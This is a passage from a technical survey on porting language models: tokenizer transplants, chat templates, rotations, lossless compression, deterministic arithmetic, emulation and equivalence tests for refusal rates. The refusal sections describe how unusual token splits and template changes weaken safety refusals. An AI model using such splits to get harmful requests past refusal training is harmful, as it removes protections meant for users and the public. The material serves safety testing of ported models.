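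The ability to answer unusually split prompts comes mainly from instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat model. Before this training, models responded to character-by-character prompts with badly misspelled text. They still recognized the words, since both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat more than 90% of them correctly. But neither version could reliably tell an unusual split from a real spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model continues the text in the same style, including its mistakes, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the user's style.

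The chat template also matters. When a small Llama model was fine-tuned without one, the share of common English words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when text is split into separate characters, models rebuild the whole words internally.

Developers can also train a model to handle unusual splits. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on puzzles about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, random splits cut its accuracy by 29.8%. Fine-tuning on varied splits kept accuracy nearly constant across splits, without lowering it on standard ones.

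Ghosh and Jyothi got a weaker result with Qwen3 8B on science questions. Training on 30 varied copies of each question raised accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%, but accuracy on standard splits rose by a similar amount, from 78.3% to 81.8%. Training on 30 identical copies raised random-split accuracy to 73.7%, so varying the copies added only about one percentage point.

### Refusals under unusual splits

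When text is split into tokens in an unusual way, a model's safety training generalizes less well than its language ability. Geh and colleagues found that three open models still understood harmful requests split this way but were more likely to answer them. They explain that safety training makes harmful answers less likely, but mainly when the request is split in the standard way. They ask whether developers should train for safety during pretraining as well as afterward.

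The remedy Steger and colleagues tested also helped against splits chosen to cause errors. But they measured answers to multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show that the remedy protects refusals. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that the work on safety covers only English, the language in which models otherwise perform best.

A re-implementation with a faulty tokenizer could therefore do well on ordinary tests and still refuse less often, as some quantized builds do. An accidental fault would usually affect only some words, so it would probably reduce refusals less than a deliberate attack would.

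### Building vectors for a new vocabulary

Developers replace a model's vocabulary to handle another language more efficiently, or to let two models exchange token numbers. Training new vectors from scratch is expensive. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, calculate them from existing ones instead. The model that receives the new tokenizer is the base, and the model that supplies it is the donor. The method works as follows, with invented numbers:

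1. For tokens that both vocabularies contain, keep the base model's vectors.
2. For a token that only the donor has, look for the shared token that matches it best in the donor. Suppose the donor's vector for "lock" is (1.0, 0.4), "key" is (1, 0) and "door" is (0.6, 0.8). "Key" matches best, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.4).
3. Find the shared token that best matches what is left, here "door", and recalculate both multipliers. The result is 0.7 × key + 0.5 × door, which equals (1.0, 0.4).
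4. Continue until the combination uses a set number of shared tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend 64.
5. Apply the same multipliers to the base model's vectors. If its "key" is (0, 2, 1) and its "door" is (1, 1, 0), the new vector for "lock" is (0.5, 1.9, 0.7).

In general,

donor vector ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ**d**ⱼ

new base vector = Σⱼ αⱼ**b**ⱼ

where **d**ⱼ and **b**ⱼ are the two models' vectors for shared token *j*, and αⱼ is its multiplier. The vectors can have different lengths in the two models because only the multipliers carry over. The method assumes that both models arrange their tokens in roughly the same pattern, apart from a rotation. Experiments support this, but nobody has proved that it always holds.

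The table gives scores before and after a transplant with 64 shared tokens and no further training. ARC consists of science questions, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Base model | New tokenizer | MMLU | ARC | LAMBADA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Llama 3 | 64.5%, 62.2% | 58.1%, 52.7% | 78.2%, 69.0% | 55.9%, 14.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | Qwen2.5 | 36.7%, 36.4% | 36.3%, 36.3% | 62.0%, 62.0% | 6.8%, 1.4% |
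| Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral NeMo | 72.0%, 70.6% | 51.4%, 48.7% | 71.7%, 64.0% | 82.6%, 78.0% |

General knowledge survived well, but the math scores in the first two rows collapsed. Goddard and Fernandes Neto attribute this to how the tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 has 1,110 number tokens of up to three digits, while Mistral NeMo and Qwen2.5 split numbers into single digits. The altered models often gave one-digit answers to problems that needed several digits. In the last row, both tokenizers use single digits, and the model kept most of its math ability.

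The small Llama's results are weaker evidence for the method than they look, because its old and new vocabularies share about 86% of their tokens, including nearly all the English tokens used in these tests. Filling every new vector with zeros gave the same scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, so these scores barely depended on the calculated vectors. The calculation mattered more for Mistral NeMo, where the overlap was 54% and using zeros lowered the MMLU score to 58.5%.

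Training the small Llama on another 2 billion tokens of English text brought its MMLU score to 37.3%, slightly above the original. Its score on XNLI, a test of reasoning in many languages, did not recover. It had fallen from 40.9% to 34.3% before the extra training and was 33.9% afterward.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes how developers gave three Qwen3 models a Portuguese tokenizer and cut the vocabulary from about 151,000 tokens to 49,000. The models largely kept their performance on hard tests but did worse on easier ones that depend more on predicting text well.

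### Training the new vectors to match the old model

A vector calculated for a new token may roughly capture the token's meaning and still interact badly with the rest of the model. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) therefore trains new vectors to reproduce the original model's attention.

The old and new tokenizers may split "methane" into different numbers of tokens, so the two versions can't be compared token by token. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl divide the text into segments, usually words, whose boundaries no token crosses in either version. In an attention layer, each earlier token contributes a vector to the result. Adding up the contributions within a word gives one vector per word in both versions. Training then reduces

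loss = average over word pairs of ‖*c*ᵢⱼ − *c*′ᵢⱼ‖²

where *c*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of word *j* to word *i* in the original model, and *c*′ᵢⱼ is the same contribution in the new version. Only the new tokens' vectors change. The comparison uses a layer about a third of the way through the model, which saves time because the later layers don't have to run.

The experiments added tokens to an existing vocabulary and set their starting vectors with FOCUS, which averages the vectors of similar tokens, rather than with matching pursuit. The table shows average scores. Translation and summary scores measure overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100.

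| Model and test languages | Tests | Original | Starting vectors | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Ukrainian | Multiple choice | 78.2 | 43.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Ukrainian | Translation and summaries | 12.7 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, four languages | Multiple choice | 58.3 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, four languages | Translation and summaries | 10.8 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, four languages | Multiple choice | 61.1 | 36.9 | 54.0 |
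| Qwen3 4B, four languages | Translation and summaries | 13.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 |

On average, the largest model recovered almost completely in seven hours of training, despite more than 80,000 new tokens. But on long documents, its score for translating from English into Ukrainian fell from 14.4 to 8.7, while its score for translating from Ukrainian into English rose from 26.3 to 27.9. The smaller models recovered much less of their ability to write.

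Neither team measured refusals. The Gemma models had no chat training, so they had little refusal behavior to lose. Goddard and Fernandes Neto advise anyone who deploys a transplanted model to test its safety first. A refusal test seems especially important when the two models use different chat markers, because the vectors for the new markers would also be approximations. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transplant can introduce faults absent from both source models.

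### Isolating the effect of a tokenizer

Comparing two released models seldom reveals what effect a new tokenizer had. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the new tokenizer turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the content. At the upper end, a 100,000-token limit allows only as much text as about 74,000 tokens did in Opus 4.6.

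Opus 4.7 changed in many other ways at the same time. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) lists shorter answers to simple questions, more reasoning and fewer calls to software tools. The model also followed instructions more literally and was better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. But it was somewhat more likely to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. An outsider can't tell whether the tokenizer contributed to any of these changes.

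Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training 14 models, each with about 1 billion weights, that differed only in their tokenizers. The models had the same design, text sources and number of training steps, and tokens they shared started with the same vectors. The researchers then tested them on easy questions altered with typing errors, missing accents, unusual formatting and similar changes. The average loss ranged from 17% of a model's accuracy, with a tokenizer called TokenMonster, to 27%, with one called Tekken.

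Decorative letters, such as bold or circled characters, reduced the models' accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, which first converts them to plain letters. This conversion also means that the model can't write decorative letters. Model size mattered less. With Llama's tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights lost 26%, 26% and 22% of their accuracy across all the changes.

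These models differed in one other way, the amount of text they trained on. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, which was about 100 GB of text with a tokenizer that reads single bytes and 471 GB with Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that this difference affected overall accuracy but didn't explain the differences in robustness.

Off-the-shelf tokenizers also differ from each other in several ways at once. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) shows why two models aren't enough to separate the causes. Suppose tokenizer B scores 60, and tokenizer T, which uses fewer tokens and keeps the roots of words whole, scores 66. Any division of the 6 points between the two features fits those scores. A third tokenizer, T°, which uses as few tokens as T but ignores roots, settles the matter:

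*S*(T) − *S*(B) = [*S*(T°) − *S*(B)] + [*S*(T) − *S*(T°)]

*S* is the score of a model trained with a given tokenizer. If the model trained with T° scores 65, using fewer tokens accounts for 5 points and keeping roots whole accounts for 1.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 25 pairs of tokenizers, each pair differing in one setting. The largest change came from building the tokenizer from English text alone, which made models worse at predicting text across 31 languages. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) examined 29 measures of tokenizers and found none that reliably predicted how well the resulting models would do, so simple statistics can't replace experiments like the first paper's.

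All of these experiments train a new model for each tokenizer, so they show how a tokenizer shapes a model during training. The tests of unusual splits and transplants are better evidence about changing a finished model's tokenizer because they start from a trained model.

### Altered chat templates

A changed template can alter a model's behavior even when the vocabulary and weights stay the same, as the extra start marker in Ollama and LMDeploy did on math problems. The template may matter even more for refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the tokens that open the assistant's turn carry a strong internal signal of whether the conversation is harmful, in chat models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. A re-implementation that omits or replaces these tokens might weaken the signal, but finding the signal there doesn't prove that refusals depend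 on it.

Training experiments also link the template to refusal. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's replies. Training on harmless replies weakened refusal more when the examples used the chat template than when they didn't. The difference persisted when the researchers tested the models in other formats, so a match between the training and test formats doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that safety training ties refusal to the template's markers, and that training on many harmless replies after the same markers weakens the link. They recommend leaving the template out during distillation but keeping it when people use the model.

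The format of a safety test matters for quantized models too, since some normally refuse a request but comply when a tester uses the chat format to start their reply. An operator can also change the template to make a model safer. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), a safety-oriented template and system prompt together raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5%, without changing the weights.

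## Ways to move a model to new machines without changing what it computes

Most of the changes described so far alter a model's outputs at least slightly, but engineers also use methods meant to leave the outputs alone. Some of these change the weights in ways that cancel out, so the new version computes the same function as the original, meaning that both would give the same result for every input on a computer that never rounded. Other methods reproduce the original numbers exactly.

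| Method | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, rescaling or rotating weights | The function | Small rounding errors |
| Lossless compression | Every bit of the weights | Time to decompress |
| Speculative decoding | The probabilities of different replies | The original must still run, alongside a second model |
| Fixed-order arithmetic | Every bit of the results it covers, on any suitable chip | The fastest circuits stay unused |
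| Emulation | Every bit of the old machine's results | Far slower computation |

### Different weights, same function

An example network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products to get the output. The table shows three versions of this network, each given the inputs 1 and 2.

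| Version | First neuron (in; out) | Second neuron (in; out) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1; 4 | 0.5, 1; −2 | 4 × 1 − 2 × 2.5 = −1 |
| Neurons swapped | 0.5, 1; −2 | 3, −1; 4 | −2 × 2.5 + 4 × 1 = −1 |
| First neuron rescaled | 6, −2; 2 | 0.5, 1; −2 | 2 × 2 − 2 × 2.5 = −1 |

The three versions give the same output for every input. Swapping the neurons only changes the order in which the final sum is added. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights doubles its result, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the doubling. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) gives both rules for ReLU networks of any size. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders, and each neuron can also have any positive scale. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that swapping works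 in the MLP layers of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

On a real computer, doubling a weight normally causes no rounding error because it changes only the exponent, but tripling it can cause one. Swapping two neurons is also harmless if their outputs are the only ones being added, because *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* round to the same number. Reordering thousands of neurons changes the order of a long sum, which can change its last digits.

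*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, also covers looser symmetries that preserve a network's outputs on only some inputs. Two versions of a model related by such a symmetry could agree on every test prompt and differ on other inputs.

### Rotating the internal state

Transformers have another symmetry. A model's internal state is a vector with thousands of dimensions. In many current models, each layer first applies RMSNorm, which rescales this vector to a standard length. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so an engineer can rotate every state without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights that write to the state apply the rotation and the weights that read from it undo it.

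For example, take the state (3, 4) and a reader with weights (1, 2). Leaving out the rescaling, the reader computes 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. Now replace every pair (*a*, *b*) with ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*a* − *b*)/√2), which preserves lengths. The state becomes roughly (4.95, −0.71) and the weights (2.12, −0.71). Without rounding, the result is still 11, but with these two-decimal numbers it is 10.998. In general,

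(**x***Q*)(*Q*ᵀ**w**) = **x** · **w**, because *QQ*ᵀ is the identity matrix

where **x** is the state, **w** the reader's weights and *Q* the rotation. (Strictly, *Q* can be any orthogonal matrix, which includes reflections like the one in the example.)

*SliceGPT* (2024) states as a theorem that rotating a model's state can preserve the function the model computes, and uses this for pruning. After a suitable rotation, some dimensions of the state matter so little that an engineer can delete them, although deleting them does change the function.

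*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses rotations to prepare a model for 4-bit rounding. A state such as (10, 0) has one very large entry, which forces a coarse rounding step. The transformation above turns it into (7.07, 7.07), whose smaller maximum allows a finer step. With weights, intermediate values and cache all in 4 bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. In *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), a rotation fixed a port to an 8-bit integer chip. The designers built the rotation into the weights beforehand, so the chip needed no change. The rotation improved accuracy about as much as two extra bits would, which was enough to turn a garbled translation into exactly the expected one.

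Not every transformer's state can be rotated without changing what the model computes. LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the state's entries, so *SliceGPT* first has to move that subtraction into the neighboring weights. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that rotation generally changes the function of models that normalize a layer's output and then multiply each entry by its own learned factor.

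Ashkboos and colleagues say that the rotation leaves the output unchanged "assuming sufficient precision". *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (2026) gives an idea of how much precision that takes by measuring how far a combination of 46 small rotations was from a true rotation, which would score zero. The deviation was 0.000015 in FP32, 0.006 in FP16 and 0.051 in BF16. Even if the engineer calculates the rotated weights very precisely, saving them in 16 bits rounds nearly all of them again. A rotated 16-bit model is therefore a new build, although its rounding errors are far smaller than those of a 4-bit model.

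### Compressing weights without loss

Lossless compression shrinks the weight file and restores every bit when the model runs. It works because the BF16 format stores exponents inefficiently. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in the language models they examined, and a few of those are very common, so each 8-bit exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information.

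DFloat11 gives common exponents shorter codes and leaves the sign and mantissa unchanged. Suppose a file contains only four different exponents, which occur 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time. Codes of equal length would need 2 bits each, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 bits. A decoder can still find where each code ends because no code is the beginning of another.

DFloat11 reduced 15 models to between 68% and 72% of their original size. Llama 3.1 405B went from 812 GB to 551 GB, so it fit on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs instead of needing two. Zhang and colleagues compared the restored weights of all 15 models with the originals and found that every bit matched. The software expands the weights to BF16 just before using them, so it can run the ordinary multiplication kernels. This adds a fixed delay to every step, which matters less when a server processes many requests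 together.

Newer systems avoid most of the delay by decompressing inside the multiplication kernel. *ZipServ* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a 3-bit code for the exponents of nearly all weights, because seven consecutive exponents cover about 97% of them. It generated text 1.22 times as fast as vLLM on average, with weights at 71% to 72% of their original size. On some data-center GPUs with very fast memory, however, its kernel can be slower than NVIDIA's. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports up to 1.6 times the throughput with a related method that also handles other number formats.

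Lossless compression lets a model fit on a smaller machine without changing its weights, but a new kernel may still add the products in a different order, so the replies can differ.

### Letting the original check a cheaper model

Speculative decoding uses a fast draft model to propose several tokens, which the original then checks all at once. The draft can be a quantized copy of the original. Let *p* be the probability that the original gives to a proposed token, and *q* the draft's. Under random sampling, the rule is

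chance of accepting the token = min(1, *p*/*q*)

If the original rejects a token, the engine draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft gave too little probability.

Suppose the original gives "You" a 60% probability and "Sorry" 40%, while the draft gives them 80% and 20%. The engine accepts three in four of the draft's "You" proposals, so it prints "You" 60% of the time. It accepts every "Sorry", which accounts for another 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "You" and prints "Sorry" instead, bringing "Sorry" to 40%. Both probabilities match the original's.

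The engine accepted the draft's token 80% of the time here. As Felicio notes, the acceptance rate under sampling is always one minus the total variation between the two models. Under greedy decoding, the engine accepts a token only if it is also the original's top choice. Felicio found that total variation predicted the greedy acceptance rate in vLLM with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

In speculative decoding, a poor draft model slows generation but, in theory, doesn't change what the original model tends to write. A 4-bit copy that has lost half its refusals could therefore serve as the draft without making the system less safe. In practice the match isn't perfect, because checking several tokens at once can change the rounding. A larger limitation is that the original must already run on the new machine, so speculative decoding can speed up a ported model but can't replace porting it.

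### Arithmetic that gives the same bits on every chip

Two GPUs usually produce different last digits for two reasons. The software picks a different kernel for each chip, and the chips' tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, round in undocumented ways that vary between generations. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, remove both causes from the model's linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. Their system, ReproFuse, follows these rules:

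1. It avoids the tensor cores and uses the GPU's general-purpose circuits, which follow a published standard (IEEE 754) that fixes every bit of a result.
2. It chooses each kernel's settings from the size of the matrices alone. The usual practice is to test several settings and keep the fastest, and on three GPUs this gave the same answer for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes.
3. It cuts each long sum into fixed segments and adds the subtotals in a fixed order.

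Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four tests, using three NVIDIA chips with different designs (the A100, L40S and H100). They compared ReproFuse with ordinary BF16 and with LayerCast, an earlier method that stores most weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32.

| Method | Problems with different replies on different GPUs | Typical change in the margin between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BF16 | 31% to 100% | 0.063 |
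| LayerCast | 0% to 0.51% | 0.00002 to 0.00004 |
| ReproFuse | 0% in 11 of 12 tests, 0.08% in the other | None between A100 and L40S; 0.000008 against H100 |

The 0.08% was a single math problem, in which two tokens tied exactly on the H100 but not on the other two chips. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't yet control. The final answer was the same on all three chips.

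More precision, as in LayerCast, makes flips rarer but never eliminates them. The flip rate falls only in proportion to the error, so ten times more precision means about ten times fewer flips.

ReproFuse doesn't use the tensor cores, but it still ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads 16-bit weights from memory instead of 32-bit ones. In principle it should work on any chip that follows the standard, but Cooper and colleagues tested it only on NVIDIA chips. Other systems offer narrower guarantees. *BlockLock* (2026), for example, guarantees identical bits only within one fixed combination of hardware and software, and treats each GPU design as a separate case.

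ReproFuse also doesn't reproduce what the original model computed with ordinary kernels, so switching an existing model to it is a small port. A developer who wants a model to last would do better to adopt fixed-order arithmetic before testing the model's safety, so that the tests are run on the version that later machines can reproduce.

Another way is to use integer arithmetic, because integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. QuaRot multiplies 4-bit integers and adds the products as 32-bit integers, so any chip should get the same sums. It then converts the sums to FP16 for the next steps, where rounding differences can return. A fully portable integer model would need fixed rules for those steps too. Converting an existing model to integers is also a form of quantization, which changes its behavior once, at conversion.

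None of these methods helps if the input changes. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, GPUs that otherwise agreed completely seemed to give different outputs on up to 37.6% of problems.

### Emulating the old machine

An emulator is a program that imitates one machine on another. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents one that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every bit of a GPU's results. It was meant for inspectors checking whether a country or company is running the AI workloads it declares, but it also shows that a model can still produce the same results when its original chips are no longer available.

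The emulator has to reproduce each rounding step. An A100's tensor core adds eight products at a time to a running total. Before adding, it lines them all up with the largest and cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window. The chip also approximates exponentials in its own way, so Cankaya recorded its output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. Another catalog lists which kernel NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix size.

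For Qwen3 4B on an A100, the emulator matched the complete 36-layer model bit for bit on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It also matched separate MLP blocks on L40, L40S and H100 chips. The main failure was on the H100 with a 100-token input, where 37.9% of the values in one step differed because the library had switched to a proprietary kernel. The emulator doesn't yet cover chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Cankaya expects mixture-of-experts models to pose no new obstacle because they use the same basic operations.

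Some results can't be reproduced because, in a few kernels, parallel threads add their subtotals to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these "atomic" additions only in certain kernels for integer-quantized models. Qwen3 8B in GPTQ format gave varying results with one of vLLM's kernels and constant results with another, so an operator can often avoid the problem by switching kernels.

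To make emulation possible later, an archive has to record:

- the exact type of chip
- the weights in the format actually used
- how the operator divided the work between chips
- the versions of all software, including custom kernels
- the batch size at every step

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) makes a similar demand of open-source AI. Projects such as Debian already aim for reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Hatta argues that an AI system's declared inputs must include the software tools and hardware.

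Emulation is slow. Cankaya's figures imply that rechecking 3,200 conversations with a large model, each 6,000 tokens long, would take at least 30 powerful server processors a day. That is practical for an audit or a reference copy but not for serving millions of users.

### Emulation or porting

Archivists have debated a similar choice since the 1990s. Old documents often need software that no longer runs, so archivists can either convert the documents to a new format, which they call migration, or emulate the old computer. In *Avoiding Technological Quicksand* (1999), Jeff Rothenberg argued for emulation, because each migration takes new work and can lose something without anyone noticing. David Bearman replied in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records* (1999) that Rothenberg was trying to preserve the workings of the system that produced the records, when an archive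 needs only the records and their value as evidence.

Rothenberg's argument for emulation is stronger for language models than for most documents. An archivist can read a converted letter and see whether a paragraph is missing, but nobody can inspect converted weights and see that the model now refuses fewer requests. An emulator is also easier to verify than a port, because its output can be checked for an exact match with the stored bits. If a port's output differs in the last digits, someone must judge which differences matter. Bearman's objection still applies, since reproducing every rounding error may be wasted effort if an institution wants to preserve what a model's actions achieve.

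Emulators also become obsolete. Running an old emulator inside a newer one multiplies the slowdowns, so three layers that each slow the work tenfold would together slow it a thousandfold. Rewriting the emulator for each new machine avoids this, and mistakes are easy to catch by comparing its results with the stored bits. An institution could use a fast port for daily work and check it against a slow emulator.

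### Drift over repeated ports

A model that lasts for centuries would need to be ported many times. Suppose each port shifts the refusal rate by one percentage point. If the direction is random each time, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical drift after *n* ports is √*n* points, or 5 points after 25 ports. If the shifts all go the same way, the drift after 25 ports is 25 points.

Reality could easily fall in between. If 60% of ports lower the rate and 40% raise it, the expected fall after 25 ports is 5 points, give or take about 5. After 100 ports it is 20 points, give or take about 10, so even a slight bias eventually outweighs the random variation. Kaya's 4-bit builds shifted different models in opposite directions, which suggests that the direction can vary, but a series of ports made with similar tools might share a bias.

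*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to an experiment on this. The researchers wanted many people to host parts of a model without any of them being able to assemble a complete copy, so they repeatedly applied random rotations that cancel between neighboring parts. Each step preserves the function in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors accumulate.

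After 10,000 rotation steps in FP32, the perplexity of Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B had changed by less than 0.01. In FP16 and BF16, the models drifted until they were unusable. The 16-bit copies stayed stable through all 10,000 steps when each rotation was applied to a high-precision master copy and a fresh 16-bit copy was rounded from it every time.

Their analysis explains the difference. For rotations, the relative error in the weights is at most about

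*n* × *d* × *u* × κ

where *n* is the number of steps, *d* the width of the weight matrix, *u* the rounding error of a single operation and κ a measure of how strongly the matrix magnifies errors. With 10,000 steps and *d* and κ both at 1,000, the limit is about 100 in FP32 and one in a million in the 64-bit format FP64. These are worst cases, and the measured drift in FP32 was far smaller. The limit grows much faster if the steps also stretch the state. With transformations that stretch some directions 1% more than others, it would be about 2,100 times as high after 1,000 steps as with pure rotations.

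The experiment measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they still refused harmful requests, and real ports change more than the basis of the weights. But it shows that repeatedly copying and rounding a model can ruin it even when each step is nearly exact.

Long and colleagues' master copy still accumulates a little error, because each step changes it. An institution that archives the original weights can avoid this accumulation by making every port from them. Each version is then one port away from the original, so the drift stays near one point however many versions there are. Archivists have tried the same idea. In *Migration on Request* (2002), Phil Mellor, Paul Wheatley and Derek Sergeant proposed that an archive keep the original file and convert from it each time someone requests a copy. For a language model, the one-point figure assumes that porting from the original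 is no harder than porting from the latest version, which may be false if the new machines work very differently.

The remedy also needs an original that still runs. The archived weights alone don't record how often the model refused or what it wrote. Without a working original, engineers can compare a new port only with the previous port or with stored replies. Comparing it with the previous port lets the drift build up again. If 25 ports in a row each pass a test with a tolerance of one point, the last can still be 25 points from the original. Stored replies avoid that, but they cover only the prompts that someone saved. An emulator could show how the original would have answered a new kind of request, even if each reply took hours.

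## How to test whether a re-implementation behaves like the original

Anyone who ports a model has to decide how much its behavior may change, then show that it has changed no more than that. Many testers instead run a benchmark on both versions and report that they are equivalent if they find no statistically significant difference.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The smaller a test is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference between the original and the re-implementation. Suppose a tester gives both the same 200 harmful prompts. Thirteen replies change from refusal to compliance and seven change the other way, so the refusal rate falls by 3 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the fall isn't statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −7.4 to +1.4 points, so the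 re-implementation could plausibly refuse 6 or 7 points less often. With 2,000 prompts and the same proportions, the interval would run from −4.4 to −1.6 points, and the tester would conclude that the refusal rate had fallen.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None of the people making these claims said in advance how large a difference they would count as negligible, or released the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim. Small tests were a less common problem. Of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess, only one was based on fewer questions than Singh's formula requires for a tolerance of 2 points.

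Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between an original and a quantized copy, each on one test. The median churn was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The table shows how many comparisons had enough data to determine whether the copy's accuracy was within 2 points of the original's.

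| Builds | Equivalent within 2 points | Detectably different | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, from the open-source community | 4.9% | 26.5% | 69.2% |
| Newer, from one vendor | 17.2% | 6.1% | 77.7% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because a difference can be both real and smaller than 2 points. The newer builds changed only about a third as many answers, but most of their tests were still inconclusive.

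### An equivalence test

In an equivalence test, the tester assumes that behavior has changed too much unless the data show otherwise:

1. Before seeing any results, choose a tolerance, such as a refusal rate within 2 points of the original's.
2. Give both versions the same prompts with the same settings, and have the same judge label the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
3. Calculate the shift and its 90% interval, where *N* is the number of prompts:

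   shift ± 1.645 × √[(churn − shift²) / *N*]

4. Accept the new version only if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance.
5. Run the same test on a harmless alteration of the original, as a baseline.

The interval is 90% because it combines two tests, one for each end of the tolerance, and each has a 5% risk of error. Suppose that out of 2,500 prompts, 130 go from refusal to compliance and 120 go the other way. The change in refusal rate is −0.4 points and the interval runs from −1.4 to +0.6, so the new version passes with a tolerance of 2 points. The test with 200 prompts fails because its 90% interval reaches −6.7. A version can also pass despite a significant difference. If 1,050 of 20,000 prompts go from refusal to compliance and 950 go the other way, the interval runs from −0.9 to −0.1, which excludes zero but is within the tolerance.

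Using the same prompts for both versions greatly reduces the number needed, because prompts on which the versions agree add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Singh estimates a reduction by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark. Those figures are for accuracy, but the same calculation works for any yes-or-no label, including whether the model refuses.

Statistics can't supply the tolerance. A 2-point loss of refusals might be acceptable for rude jokes and unacceptable for weapons.

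*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* applies such a test to harmful replies, with a tolerance of 5 points. When replies began with a few supplied words of compliance, both 4-bit models passed, with intervals from −3.0 to +3.0 for Llama-3.2-3B and from −3.6 to +0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Neither passed by Kaya's own labels, which covered fewer replies and gave intervals from −9.1 to +10.7 and from −10.8 to +0.3, respectively. The same Llama build did shift on jailbreaks when it wrote its replies from the start, so a pass applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

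Kaya's baseline was an 8-bit build. If a baseline fails the test, the sample is probably too small or the labels too unreliable. The tester still has to make sure the baseline is harmless, since even an 8-bit cache can weaken refusal.

A passing result also applies only to the build that was tested. Singh made GPTQ and AWQ builds with five samples of the text used to set the rounding in both methods. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

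### How many prompts a test needs

The number depends on the churn *c*. To detect a shift of size *d*, a tester needs about

*n* = [1.96√*c* + 0.84√(*c* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

prompts. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. If 10% of labels change and the shift is 2 points, then

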